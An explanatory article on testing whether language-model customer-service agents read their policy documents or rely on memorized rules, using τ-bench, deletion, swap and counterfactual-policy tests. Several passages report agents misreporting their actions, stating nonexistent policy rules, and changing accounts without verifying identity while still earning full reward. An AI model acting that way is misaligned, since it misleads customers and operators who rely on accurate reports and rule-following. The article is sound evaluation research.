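# Do Language-Model Agents Read Their Policy Documents or Memorize Training Rules?

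## What is a policy document, and what does it mean to generalize to a new one?

A customer-service agent built on a language model talks with customers in text and calls software tools that look up or change the company's records. The operator, the company or developer that deploys the agent, writes rules for it, such as who can get a refund, which fares a customer can change, and what to check first. These rules are the policy document, and operators usually put them in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. Below, "policy" means these rules, although papers on reinforcement learning use the word for the model being trained.

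Developers often train such agents in a few simulated businesses, mostly airlines and shops. Operators then deploy them under rules that did not appear in training. An agent might learn to apply whatever rules it receives, or it might learn only the rules of one airline and one shop. The scores that developers normally report do not distinguish these outcomes very well.

### A conversation with an airline

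The best-known simulations come from τ-bench, a benchmark launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benchmark with a short exchange in which a customer wants to switch their latest reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day. The agent's system prompt contains the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the airline's policy. Under the policy, customers cannot change basic economy tickets or cancel them more than 24 hours after booking.

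The agent calls a tool that reads the reservation, which shows a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. The agent can't change a basic economy ticket, but only 21 hours have passed since booking, so it offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer decides just to cancel, and the agent calls a second tool that writes the cancellation into the database.

A language model also plays the customer. A hidden instruction gives it an identity and a goal, and it sees the agent's messages but not the tool calls.

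The tools enforce only some of the rules. They return an error if the agent uses a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the cancellation tool does not check the cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel 30 hours after booking without getting an error. The airline policy of τ²-bench, the second version of the benchmark, contains an explicit warning about this. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also includes the agent's system prompt, which consists of a few generic lines and a slot for the policy. An experimenter can change the rules by pasting different text into the slot.

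### How τ-bench scores an episode

Each episode scores 1 or 0. Each task comes with the database changes that a correct agent would make, and Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instruction until the policy allowed only one outcome. After the conversation, a program checks whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent told the customer any required information. The agent must pass both checks, because their results are multiplied, and nothing else in the conversation affects the score. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle, exchange two other items, and hear how much money each option would save. The agent succeeds if its only database change is the bottle's return and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

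This scheme does not allow for an agent that disagrees with its instructions. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the policy in τ-bench is authoritative by construction, so a departure from it is an error.

However, the score mostly misses violations of rules that leave no trace in the database. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to get an explicit yes before it changes anything, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that skips this step can still earn a 1. Some of the original answer keys were also wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The excluded tasks include some whose keys require cancellations that the policy forbids. An agent that applies the policy correctly fails these tasks, and training on them rewards it for breaking the policy. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the third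 version, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits.

The usual headline number is pass^1, the average share of trials that succeed. Because both models vary their wording, the same task can go well once and badly the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore added pass^k, the chance that k separate trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If c out of n trials succeed, the estimate for a task is

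C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n.

Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks four times. The first agent succeeds in all four trials of one task and in two trials of the other. The second succeeds in three trials of each. Both have a pass^1 of 0.75. For pass^2, the first agent gets 1 on the task it always solved and 1/6 on the other, for an average of 0.58. The second gets 3/6 on both, for an average of 0.50. At pass^4, the first agent scores 0.50 and the second scores zero. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, so it rises with k. An operator who needs a refund rule to hold on every call should care more about pass^k. In the original experiments, OpenAI's gpt-4o scored about 61% on retail tasks by pass^1 but only about 25% by pass^8.

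### The domains and their rules

A domain is one simulated business with its own database, tools, policy document and tasks. The τ-bench family has four domains. Barres dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026.

| Domain | First version | Tasks at introduction | Who has tools | What distinguishes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | τ-bench | 115 | Agent | Conditions on the status of an order; actions that work only once |
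| Airline | τ-bench | 50 | Agent | Allowances and exceptions that depend on membership, cabin and timing |
| Telecom | τ²-bench | 114 | Agent and customer | Procedures for finding and fixing a fault |
| Banking | τ³-bench | 97 | Agent and customer | Product terms and procedures across 698 documents |

Most retail rules set conditions that must be met before an action is allowed. A customer can cancel an order only while it is pending, and only for one of two reasons. The tool for exchanging items works once per order, so the agent has to list every item to be exchanged before calling it.

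Airline rules combine several conditions. The number of free checked bags depends on membership level and cabin class, with three of each, which gives nine combinations. Compensation depends on membership, insurance, cabin and whether the airline cancelled or delayed the flight, and the agent may offer it only if the customer asks.

In telecom, much of the document is closer to a repair manual. The customer's phone has its own state, and only the customer can turn off airplane mode or reseat the SIM card, so the agent has to talk them through these steps. A task succeeds if the phone works at the end. The document also includes permission rules. For example, an agent may lift a suspension once the customer has paid all overdue bills, but not if the contract has expired.

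In the banking domain of *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt contains no business rules, and the agent must search for them and for many of the tools it needs.

The airline and retail domains each have three versions with somewhat different tasks, rules and tools, so a score on τ-bench airline is not directly comparable with one on τ²-bench airline.

### Two ways of training an agent

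Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on finished example conversations. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent produced, training adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable given everything before it, including the policy. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with SFT on about 2,000 synthetic conversations from nine scenarios to give the model basic competence with tools.

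In reinforcement learning (RL) there is no example to copy. The model attempts the task itself, with a simulated customer and a working database, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares them with one another. If attempt i earns the reward R_i, its advantage is

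A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With eight attempts and two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the agent's tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. This update excludes the customer's messages and the tool results, which the agent did not write. A clipping rule limits how much the objective can gain from one large change in probability, and MUA-RL adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference model.

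Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, point out that every agent token in an attempt receives the same credit, so a correct refusal early in a failed conversation becomes less likely, along with the later mistake. If all attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The reward can also cover less than the benchmark's score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped the required-information check during RL because it interfered with learning to use the tools, so success depended only on the final database.

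Neither SFT nor GRPO accounts for how an agent arrived at a correct action. Both treat an agent that looked up the 24-hour rule in its prompt the same as one that remembered it from a thousand earlier episodes.

### Reading and memorization

At each turn a τ²-bench agent receives the policy, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls, as *Cortex* (2026) lists them. With the tools held fixed, one can write the agent as

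p(a | h, P)

which is the probability of taking action a given the history h and the policy document P. Let right(h, P) stand for the correct action at that point under that policy. (Sometimes several actions would do, but one is enough to make the point.)

Policy reading is behavior that changes correctly when only the policy's text changes. If an agent was trained with policy P₀ and someone replaces it with P₁, an agent that reads takes the action right(h, P₀) under P₀ and right(h, P₁) under P₁. Rule memorization is acting on rules stored in the model's weights, whatever the current document contains. An agent that has memorized P₀ takes right(h, P₀) in both cases.

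As long as the document is always P₀, the two agents take the same action at every point in every conversation. They leave the database in the same state and earn the same reward, so they get the same advantages in GRPO and fit the examples equally well in SFT. No amount of testing under P₀ can distinguish them, even with new customers and new orders, because the correct action still follows from P₀.

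Now suppose the airline in the earlier conversation shortens its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12. The customer and the reservation are the same, and 21 hours have still passed since booking. Unless some other rule allows a cancellation, the agent now has to refuse. An agent that reads the policy refuses and scores 1, while one that has memorized the old window cancels the ticket, which the tool allows, and scores 0. A counterfactual policy is a document edited in this way, so that the right action differs from the one under the original or from what the model would do by default. It can distinguish the two agents only in conversations where the original and edited policies require different actions. If the customer had called 30 hours after booking, both agents would have refused.

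The distinction between reading and memorizing applies to each rule separately. For example, a model might look up a fee in the policy document but apply a cancellation rule it memorized in training.

Stored rules can also come from outside agent training. A model has a prior, an expectation of what a rule will be before it reads the document, and its prior for a cheap airline ticket is probably quite good. Yao and colleagues chose retail and airlines partly because they could write those policies from common sense. When they deleted the policy document, gpt-4o's performance fell far more in airline than in retail. A model can also infer some rules from its tools. For example, a retail customer can exchange an order only after delivery, and the exchange tool is named exchange_delivered_order_items.

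### How far away is the new policy?

"Generalizing to a new policy" can mean anything from serving another customer under the same rules to working in an industry the agent has never encountered. It helps to order these cases by their distance from training, but the order is rough because an operator can also reformat a document without changing any rules.

The smallest form of generalization is to a new task under a known policy. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench and sets aside 34 others from the same domain, 10 for development and 24 for testing. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent has merely learned the answers to particular tasks, but it cannot distinguish reading the policy from memorizing its rules, for the reason just given.

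An edited policy changes some of the rules but keeps the same business. For example, a gold member flying business class had three free checked bags in the benchmark's 2024 airline policy and has four in the τ²-bench version. Someone who checks four bags owes 50 dollars under the old rule and nothing under the new one. The agent has to work out the number of paid bags itself, so an agent that has memorized the 2024 table will charge the fee. This error won't show up on tasks that don't involve that baggage allowance.

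The next case is a new company in a known industry. Because the τ-bench family has only one company per industry, the example here is a hypothetical second airline with four fare classes, a six-hour cancellation window, its own loyalty points and different tool names. Customers would still ask for changes and refunds, so an agent trained on the first airline would start with some useful expectations, but also a fair number of wrong ones. This may be the most common situation in deployment.

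A new industry removes most of that help. Zhao, Wen and colleagues run RL on the original airline and retail tasks and then test on telecom and banking, among others. Telecom is then a held-out domain, meaning that its policy, tools and tasks were all absent from the training in question. (The training in question is the RL stage; the model had already gone through SFT on other service conversations.)

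A better score on a held-out domain doesn't necessarily mean that the agent read the new policy. The airline, retail and telecom policies in τ²-bench share several nearly identical instructions: make one tool call at a time, don't make up information or procedures, deny requests that violate the policy, and transfer the customer to a human only when the agent can't handle the request. An agent could memorize these while training on one domain and follow them in another without reading either document. Training might also have made it better at calling tools and questioning customers, which helps under any policy.

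The last step is a new document format. Barres and colleagues wrote the telecom support policy in two forms, one as a manual organized around how phone service works and one as a workflow with more specific steps for each type of problem. An agent that has seen only short lists of rules may handle one form and not the other. Banking is a larger change because the agent "receives no business rules upfront" (*Learning on the Job*, 2026) and has to find the relevant text before applying it.

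## How can one tell whether an agent is using its policy?

The most obvious test is to delete the policy document and see how far the agent's score falls. Yao and colleagues did this in 2024 with two OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Domain | With policy | Without policy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2 | 56.8 | 4.4 |
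| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Retail | 20.0 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Airline | 10.8 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

They attributed GPT-4o's contrasting results to differences between the retail and airline rules. Retail rules are close to common sense, so the model could guess most of what it needed, but it couldn't use common sense to work out ad hoc airline rules, such as how many free bags a gold member gets in business class.

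Both models are far out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. A stronger model might guess more of the rules without the document, which would shrink the drop, or apply more of them when it has the document, which would widen the drop. Nobody seems to have published the same ablation for a model from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest equivalent is an experiment in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), in which an agent built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B attempted 26 business tasks. It solved 46.2% of them with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Some of this gain came from ordinary rules, such as one listing which questions the agent should decline. Without that rule, the agent tried to answer those questions by calling unrelated tools. But the policies also included warnings that certain tools were unreliable. These warnings are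 useful, but following them is not much like obeying a refund rule, so one can't compare the 32-point gain directly with the 2024 results.

### What a small drop can mean

An agent may lose only a few points without its policy for several reasons. It may have read the document but been able to guess the rules anyway, as Yao and colleagues suggested for retail. It may never have used the document. Or it may be too weak to apply what it reads. GPT-3.5 solved only about one in nine airline tasks with the policy, so its score could not fall far, and its drop of 1.2 points is less than one task out of 50. Either a model that tried and failed to follow the rules or one that ignored them could produce that result.

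A trained agent may also have memorized its policy. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), a Qwen3-32B model trained on the τ-bench policies did slightly better with about a third of its input removed than the ordinary model did with the full prompt. It therefore makes sense to run the deletion test before and after training. If the gap between the scores with and without the policy closes, the agent has probably memorized the rules. It might still read the policy and follow a changed version, but the deletion test doesn't measure this because it only removes the text.

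The benchmark can also make the drop small, because its tools enforce some of the rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) counts 32 validation checks in the retail tools of τ²-bench and 18 in the airline tools. An agent that tries to modify the same retail order twice gets an error the second time, whether or not it knows the rule.

How much an agent's score drops without its policy also depends on the mix of tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent has to prevent a forbidden change in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, but in only 7 of the 114 retail tasks. An agent without a policy will probably be too accommodating, which rarely lowers its score in retail. These counts are for a later version of the benchmark than the one Yao and colleagues used, but they suggest that common sense is only part of the reason why GPT-4o's score dropped so little in retail.

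*Veritas* (2026) identifies a different weakness in 24 airline tasks. Their reference solutions leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. An agent that refused every customer would do fairly well in this domain without reading the policy. Anyone interpreting a drop in airline scores should first find out what such an agent would score.

An agent may also read a rule but lack the facts to apply it. In one condition of *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the system prompt contains an organization's general rules, but the agent can't see which files are restricted to the human resources department. Deleting a rule about those files shouldn't make much difference to an agent that can't identify them.

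### What a large drop can mean

A large drop shows that the text made a difference. It does not show that the agent found the right rule and applied it.

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) illustrate the problem with a small experiment in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a classifier rather than an agent. For each action that an airline agent is about to take, the classifier decides whether to allow it, ask for more verification or refuse it. The input is a short summary of the customer's request, the evidence so far, the type of action and one rule. At test time the researchers changed only the rule. They measured macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision and recall for each of the three verdicts, then averages the results.

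The classifier scored 0.60 with the rule that governed the case, 0.58 with the statement that a search tool ranked closest to the situation, 0.32 with a random other statement from the benchmark and 0.21 with none. The search tool's choice was the governing rule in only 7% of cases. In the other 79 cases, an annotator judged 59 of the statements inapplicable. The classifier apparently benefited from text that resembled the case, even when the text did not contain the relevant rule, so its higher score with the governing rule may not show that it used the rule.

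This is weak evidence about agents in general. The test set had 85 decisions from 15 tasks, and the confidence interval for the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 runs from −0.23 to +0.21. The retrieved statements were also about twice as long as the random ones.

The classifier had always received a rule during training, and when tested without one it mostly answered "verify". An agent trained with a policy in every prompt might also behave strangely when the policy is missing, in which case some of its drop in performance would come from the unfamiliar prompt. Deleting the policy can also remove useful facts. In τ-bench's airline example, the current time appears next to the rules. If an experimenter deletes both, the agent can't apply a 24-hour window even if it remembers the rule perfectly.

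### Swapping policies between domains

Replacing the policy with one from another domain avoids an empty prompt. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, swapped the airline and retail policies to test measures of benchmark quality, not agents. For one measure, a language model rates from 1 to 10 how well the behavior a task expects complies with the policy. If the measure works, tasks should score much lower with the other domain's policy, and both airline and retail tasks did.

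One could run the same swap on an agent by keeping the airline's customers, tools and database, replacing the airline policy with the retail one, and scoring the agent against the original airline answers. An agent that had memorized the airline rules would keep most of its score. An agent that read its policy would find nothing about flights, so it would probably refuse the request or transfer the customer to a human. Its score would fall, except on tasks that require no change to the database, where a refusal can pass under either policy. The swap is therefore most informative on tasks that require a change.

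Unlike deleting the policy, this comparison can distinguish an agent that ignores its policy from one that reads it but could guess the rules anyway. Suppose an agent solves 60% of these tasks with its own policy and 57% with none. If it still solves 58% with the retail policy, the document hardly affects it. If it solves only 15%, it can evidently manage without a policy but does respond to the one it receives.

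However, an agent can respond to a document without applying it correctly. The retail policy wasn't written for airline customers, so there is no answer key for their requests. A low score might only mean that the mismatch between policy and tools confused the agent. A counterfactual policy with a single edited rule is a better test of accuracy.

It is unclear whether a wrong policy hurts more than a missing one, and the answer seems to depend on the setup. In the classifier experiment above, a random statement was better than none (0.32 against 0.21). But Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein also report that a mismatched policy was worse than no policy in a separate comparison of input formats.

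Deletion and swapping can only test whether an agent uses the rules that come up in the tasks. Koren and colleagues used language models to find the parts of the τ³-bench airline policy that at least three tasks conflict with. These parts made up 31% of the policy when Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge and 46% when GPT-5.4 was. An agent might ignore many of the remaining rules with little effect on its score.

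### How faulty answer keys distort the results

The earlier definition of policy reading relied on right(h, P), the correct action at a given point under a given policy. If the policy doesn't determine that action, or the answer key lists the wrong one, the score no longer measures whether the agent is reading the policy.

Cao looked for such cases in the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench, first checking the policy text clause by clause and then examining failed runs among 1,968 by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Seven of the 50 airline tasks had no uniquely correct outcome. None of the retail tasks had this problem, because the tools blocked the actions that the policy text left unclear.

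Three of the seven tasks involve compensation for a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which leaves it unclear whether a customer who keeps the reservation can have one. The answer keys for two of these tasks allow this, and in one of the two, all 12 runs failed. In one run, GPT-5 followed the stricter reading, changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly the 150 dollars in the key. The run still scored zero because the key did not include a flight change.

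GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on the seven tasks and 64.5% of its runs on the others. The gap for each of the other two models was only about five points. These figures are rough because each model had 28 runs on the affected tasks, but they show how a fault in the key can look like a difference in ability. Results on these tasks also varied more between a model's repeated attempts, which adds noise to any comparison of scores with and without the policy.

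Cao also compared these tasks with their corrected versions in τ³-bench and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven from the audit, while the policy text was identical. Sierra had altered the customers' instructions, the answer keys or both. For example, in all three compensation tasks, the customer now refuses to change or cancel the flight, and none of the keys includes a certificate. These changes repair the score for the existing tasks, but they also mean that a deletion test could give different results on τ²-bench airline and τ³-bench airline for the same agent and policy.

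An answer key that contradicts the policy causes a more systematic error. Princeton removed some keys like this from the original airline set, but the 2024 deletion experiment predates that cleanup.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5 out of 50 tasks have keys that require a forbidden action. With the policy, an agent solves 36 of the 45 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, because it follows the rules. Without the policy, it solves only 18 of the sound tasks but passes 4 of the faulty ones, because it is more accommodating. Its overall score falls 28 points, from 72% to 44%, while its score on the sound tasks falls 40 points, from 80% to 40%. Including the faulty tasks therefore understates the agent's dependence on its policy by 12 points. It also penalizes agents more the better they read the policy.

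Scoring software can give wrong results even when the answer key is correct. To calculate the correct final state, τ-bench resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because τ-bench records the agent's result first. But a separate program that scores the database after the session will score the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, corrected this error in 4,320 episodes, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Under the faulty scoring, almost every database looked correct, so deleting the policy might have appeared to lower the success rate very little.

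The problem extends well beyond τ-bench. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which systems apply written rules to cases. In the tax section of RuleArena, the program that generated the answer key omitted an instruction to enter zero if a subtotal was negative. In one case, this turned a $703 tax bill into a $387 refund. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. Regrading the same responses with the corrected key raised the number accepted for all three models tested, because the original key had marked down many responses that followed the written rule. For GPT6 Luna, the number rose from 241 to 261.

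A scoring program in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a related problem with answers of zero, the number of accepted answers for each of the three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

In another LegalBench example, the model must decide whether a taxpayer owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code, but the excerpt in the prompt stops just before the tax rates. A model can calculate the amount only if it remembers the rates from elsewhere. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the model applied the supplied text, and may well be evidence that it relied on memory.

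PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if a web agent's actions violate a policy. It contains 279 groups of records in which identical inputs have opposite labels, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot get them all right. Xiao and Cai chose the nine benchmarks deliberately and examined some parts of them only through individual cases, so their findings don't give an error rate for policy benchmarks as a whole.

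They also describe a fault in τ-bench's banking domain that its developers have since repaired. In earlier versions, the scoring program compared a log of tool calls along with the rest of the database. An extra valid lookup could change this log, so an agent could fail just for looking up a customer's accounts once more than necessary.

### Correct outcomes reached the wrong way

Even a correct answer key usually covers only part of what the policy requires, so an agent can skip a required confirmation and still earn full reward.

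*Willful Disobedience* (2026) estimates how common such breaches are by using a language model to extract rules from the agent's prompt and check each conversation against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs that earned full reward. Many of these breaches were minor. The model's most frequent breach across all its runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In seven more serious instances, o4-mini went ahead with account changes without verifying the customer's identity.

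Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied a broader check to newer models on τ-bench. A run counted as a success only if it also passed six tests of the agent's actions, its statements about the policy and the data, and its treatment of the customer's requests. GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Across the three models and two domains, 27% to 78% of the original successes failed at least one test.

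Some of these failures involved agents misreporting prices or saying they had done something they hadn't, rather than breaching policy. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them, so false alarms were not a major problem, but the check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

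Their separate tests for actions and statements are useful for studying policy reading, because an agent may make the correct change while telling the customer about a rule that doesn't exist. In GPT-5's flagged airline runs, about 30% of the errors were false statements about the policy, and about 35% were actions that broke it.

The same kind of check could make the deletion test more sensitive. If an agent asked for confirmation when it had the policy and stopped asking when the policy was removed, this would be good evidence that it had been using that rule. Its τ-bench score might not change, so an evaluator has to compare the individual steps with the written procedure and with the tool results available at the time.

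## What happens when the written rule contradicts what the model expects?

An experimenter can test whether an agent applies a particular rule correctly by changing that rule and checking whether the agent's behavior changes with it. Deleting or swapping the whole policy can't show this.

### Building and scoring a pair

The tester first chooses a rule and a customer whose case depends on it, as in the earlier example of cutting the airline's cancellation window from 24 hours to 12. The customer's instructions, the tools and the database stay the same, but the edited version needs its own answer key, which has to follow from the new text. The tester also has to check the policy for other mentions of the window and confirm that the tools don't enforce the old one. The agent then attempts both versions, and each attempt scores 1 or 0 as usual.

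Suppose an agent solves 80 out of 100 tasks under the original policy and 60 under the edited one. These two figures don't determine how many pairs it got fully right. If a and b are the two success rates, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share of pairs fully right ≤ min(a, b)

so the answer here is anything from 40% to 60%. At 60%, the agent solved 20 tasks only in their original form and failed another 20 in both forms, perhaps because they were hard. At 40%, it never failed both versions of a task, but it got only one version right in 60 cases.

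The share of pairs an agent gets fully right is more informative than its average accuracy, because an agent that does the same thing under both policies can't get a pair right. If every edit turns a permitted request into a forbidden one, an agent that refuses every request averages 50% but gets no pairs fully right.

Some pairs will fail by chance. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, whichever version of the policy it has, will get only 64% of pairs right. A fair baseline for the pair score is therefore pass^2 on the original tasks, the chance that two attempts at a task under the same policy both succeed. If pass^2 is 64% and the pair score is 45%, something about the edit is causing failures.

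When a rule is changed, an agent may just be responding to the new wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning flipped about 3% to 4% of three models' verdicts on clear cases, and 21.5% of Gemini Flash's. Those models were judging conversations, not serving customers, but a counterfactual test of an agent also needs a control that rewords the rule without changing the right action.

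Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, extended the idea from pairs to triples. Their agents operate computers and simulated robots, and each task has three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification. GPT-6 Astra, which learned the rules from video demonstrations, solved 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of 37 computer tasks under the three rules, and 37.8% under all three. If successes under the three rules were independent, it would have solved only about 18% under all three. The failures were therefore concentrated in the same tasks, which suggests that some tasks were hard to carry out under any rule. With no rule, the model solved 5.4%.

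The opposite approach is to keep the policy fixed and change a fact. For example, *CARE* (2026) tests whether an agent bases its decision on the result of a lookup by using pairs of customer-service cases that differ only in that result. However, an agent that has memorized the policy can get both cases right.

### Three sources of expectations

A model's expectation about a rule can come from pretraining, from agent training, or from an older version of the same policy. An experimenter can separate the first two by testing a model on the same pairs before and after agent training. If the pair score was already low before agent training, that training didn't create the problem. If the score falls during training and most of the new errors follow the rules of the training domains, the model has probably memorized those rules.

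Pretraining gives words meanings that are hard to override. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tests models that choose between named options, each with a definition in the prompt. When the experimenters swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" on one set of 600 questions, a model called Laya went by the names, so 87.7% of its decisions flipped. With the names 0 and 1, only about 10% flipped. The definitions on these questions began with "yes" or "no", so the 87.7% figure is an upper bound on the effect. An operator who gives a familiar label like "refundable" an unusual meaning may run into a similar problem.

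Models do follow some strange rules, though. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an older ChatGPT model tracked boxes and keys under rules that reversed the usual meaning of a statement. It got 70% to 80% of the states right, where guessing would have scored 50% and ignoring the reversal would have scored zero. It often did better when the experimenters replaced ordinary words with invented ones, possibly because the invented words carried fewer associations.

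Models also pick up habits from fine-tuning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes instructions that go against these habits, such as a ban on bullet points, and models frequently fail to follow them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that helps people reflect. The agent's behavior changed with rules that can be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, but telling only one version to challenge users made no difference. If the same is true of customer-service agents, an edited deadline may be an easier test than an edited instruction about manner.

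An older policy can persist outside the model's weights, for example in a record of past decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided whether to approve requests after seeing similar past cases. Flipping every recorded outcome shifted its approvals by 24.9 points towards the flipped outcomes. Most of the retrieved cases were close variants of the request, and without those the shift was 15.6 points. If an operator changes a rule but leaves hundreds of old decisions in the agent's memory, those decisions will probably still shift the agent somewhat towards the old rule.

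### When the policy is stricter than common practice

τ-bench's faulty answer keys provide an accidental test of this kind. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, took four rules in the airline and retail policies for which the answer key expects something the text doesn't allow. For example, travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but the key expects the agent to accept a work conflict. The retail policy lets a customer exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, while the key expects an identical replacement for a broken chair. Choi and colleagues treat the keys as what the company really wants, and they wrote a clarification of each rule to match.

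They also wrote three "sister tasks" for each of the 10 affected tasks. One keeps only the disputed rule, another involves a different customer or product, and the third adds complications such as a second request or a wrong passenger count. These edits change the customer's situation but leave the policy unchanged, so by themselves they test whether an agent can apply a correction to a new case.

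Gemini 3 Pro passed 1% of the airline sister tasks with the original policy and 90% of the same tasks with the human-written clarifications. Passing meant doing what the original text prohibited, so this is close to what one would hope for from an agent that reads its policy. It isn't quite a paired score, because an agent can fail a task without having followed the rule.

The retail results are less reassuring. With the original policy, Gemini passed 31% of the sister tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47%, so they often made an exchange that the text didn't allow. Most people would expect a shop to replace a broken chair with the same chair, and the models could well have followed that expectation instead of the text. Or they may have treated the rule about product options as not meant for defects. Claude also passed 30% of the airline sister tasks.

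These figures probably overstate how literally models usually follow policies. Choi and colleagues looked for tasks that four frontier models consistently failed, which favors cases where models stick to the text. Also, one of the four rules is the delay compensation rule that Cao found ambiguous.

The PolicyBank system is a memory for correcting such gaps. After each task, a second model uses the conversation and a developer's feedback to revise a stored set of rules for each tool. The sister tasks follow immediately. Gemini passed 74% of the airline sister tasks when the developer explained what the agent should have done, but only 31% when the feedback was just a pass or fail signal. A revision could also go too far. After one correction about insurance, the agent cancelled a trip for a customer who had simply changed plans, and it needed another correction to restore the limit on such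 cancellations.

### How reinforcement learning changes a prior

Nobody knows exactly how strong a prior is in a commercial model. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) therefore set the prior themselves by training small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles.

In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer opens the chest. A failed attempt produces the word "nothing" in either case. If the rule changes in a share ν of cases, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

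π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

For ν = 5%, this gives a probability of 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds about 44%.

The researchers controlled three properties of the corpus: exposure (how often a rule appears, from 900 to 90,000 games), reliability (how seldom the rule changes), and rarity (how seldom the corpus shows a timely switch to the hammer). They varied rarity by mixing games from two players. One switches with probability π(k), and the other waits until the fourth failure, which is too late to matter. Depending on the mix, the switch appeared in between one in 23 and one in 23,000 of the decisions made after two failures.

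They measured each model's switch probability,

s(k) = p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key))

by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the two actions after k failures. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that paid a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time, and measured s(k) again at the same points.

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Calculated probability of a change | s(k) before RL | s(k) after RL |
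|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before RL, the models hedged almost exactly as the games had taught them. RL moved them towards the better choice, making them switch less after a single failure of a reliable rule and more when the evidence favored switching. One might have expected RL to make them more stubborn, since the key opens most chests and so earns most of the rewards.

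Models also adjusted less to each failure when a rule was rare in the corpus than when it was common, a result that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues describe as surprising. In this setting, greater exposure to a rule did not make models less responsive to failures.

RL did strengthen the prior when the switch was rare. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it on the standard budget, and RL cut the model's small initial probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. GRPO can only reinforce actions the model tries, and it kept rewarding the key.

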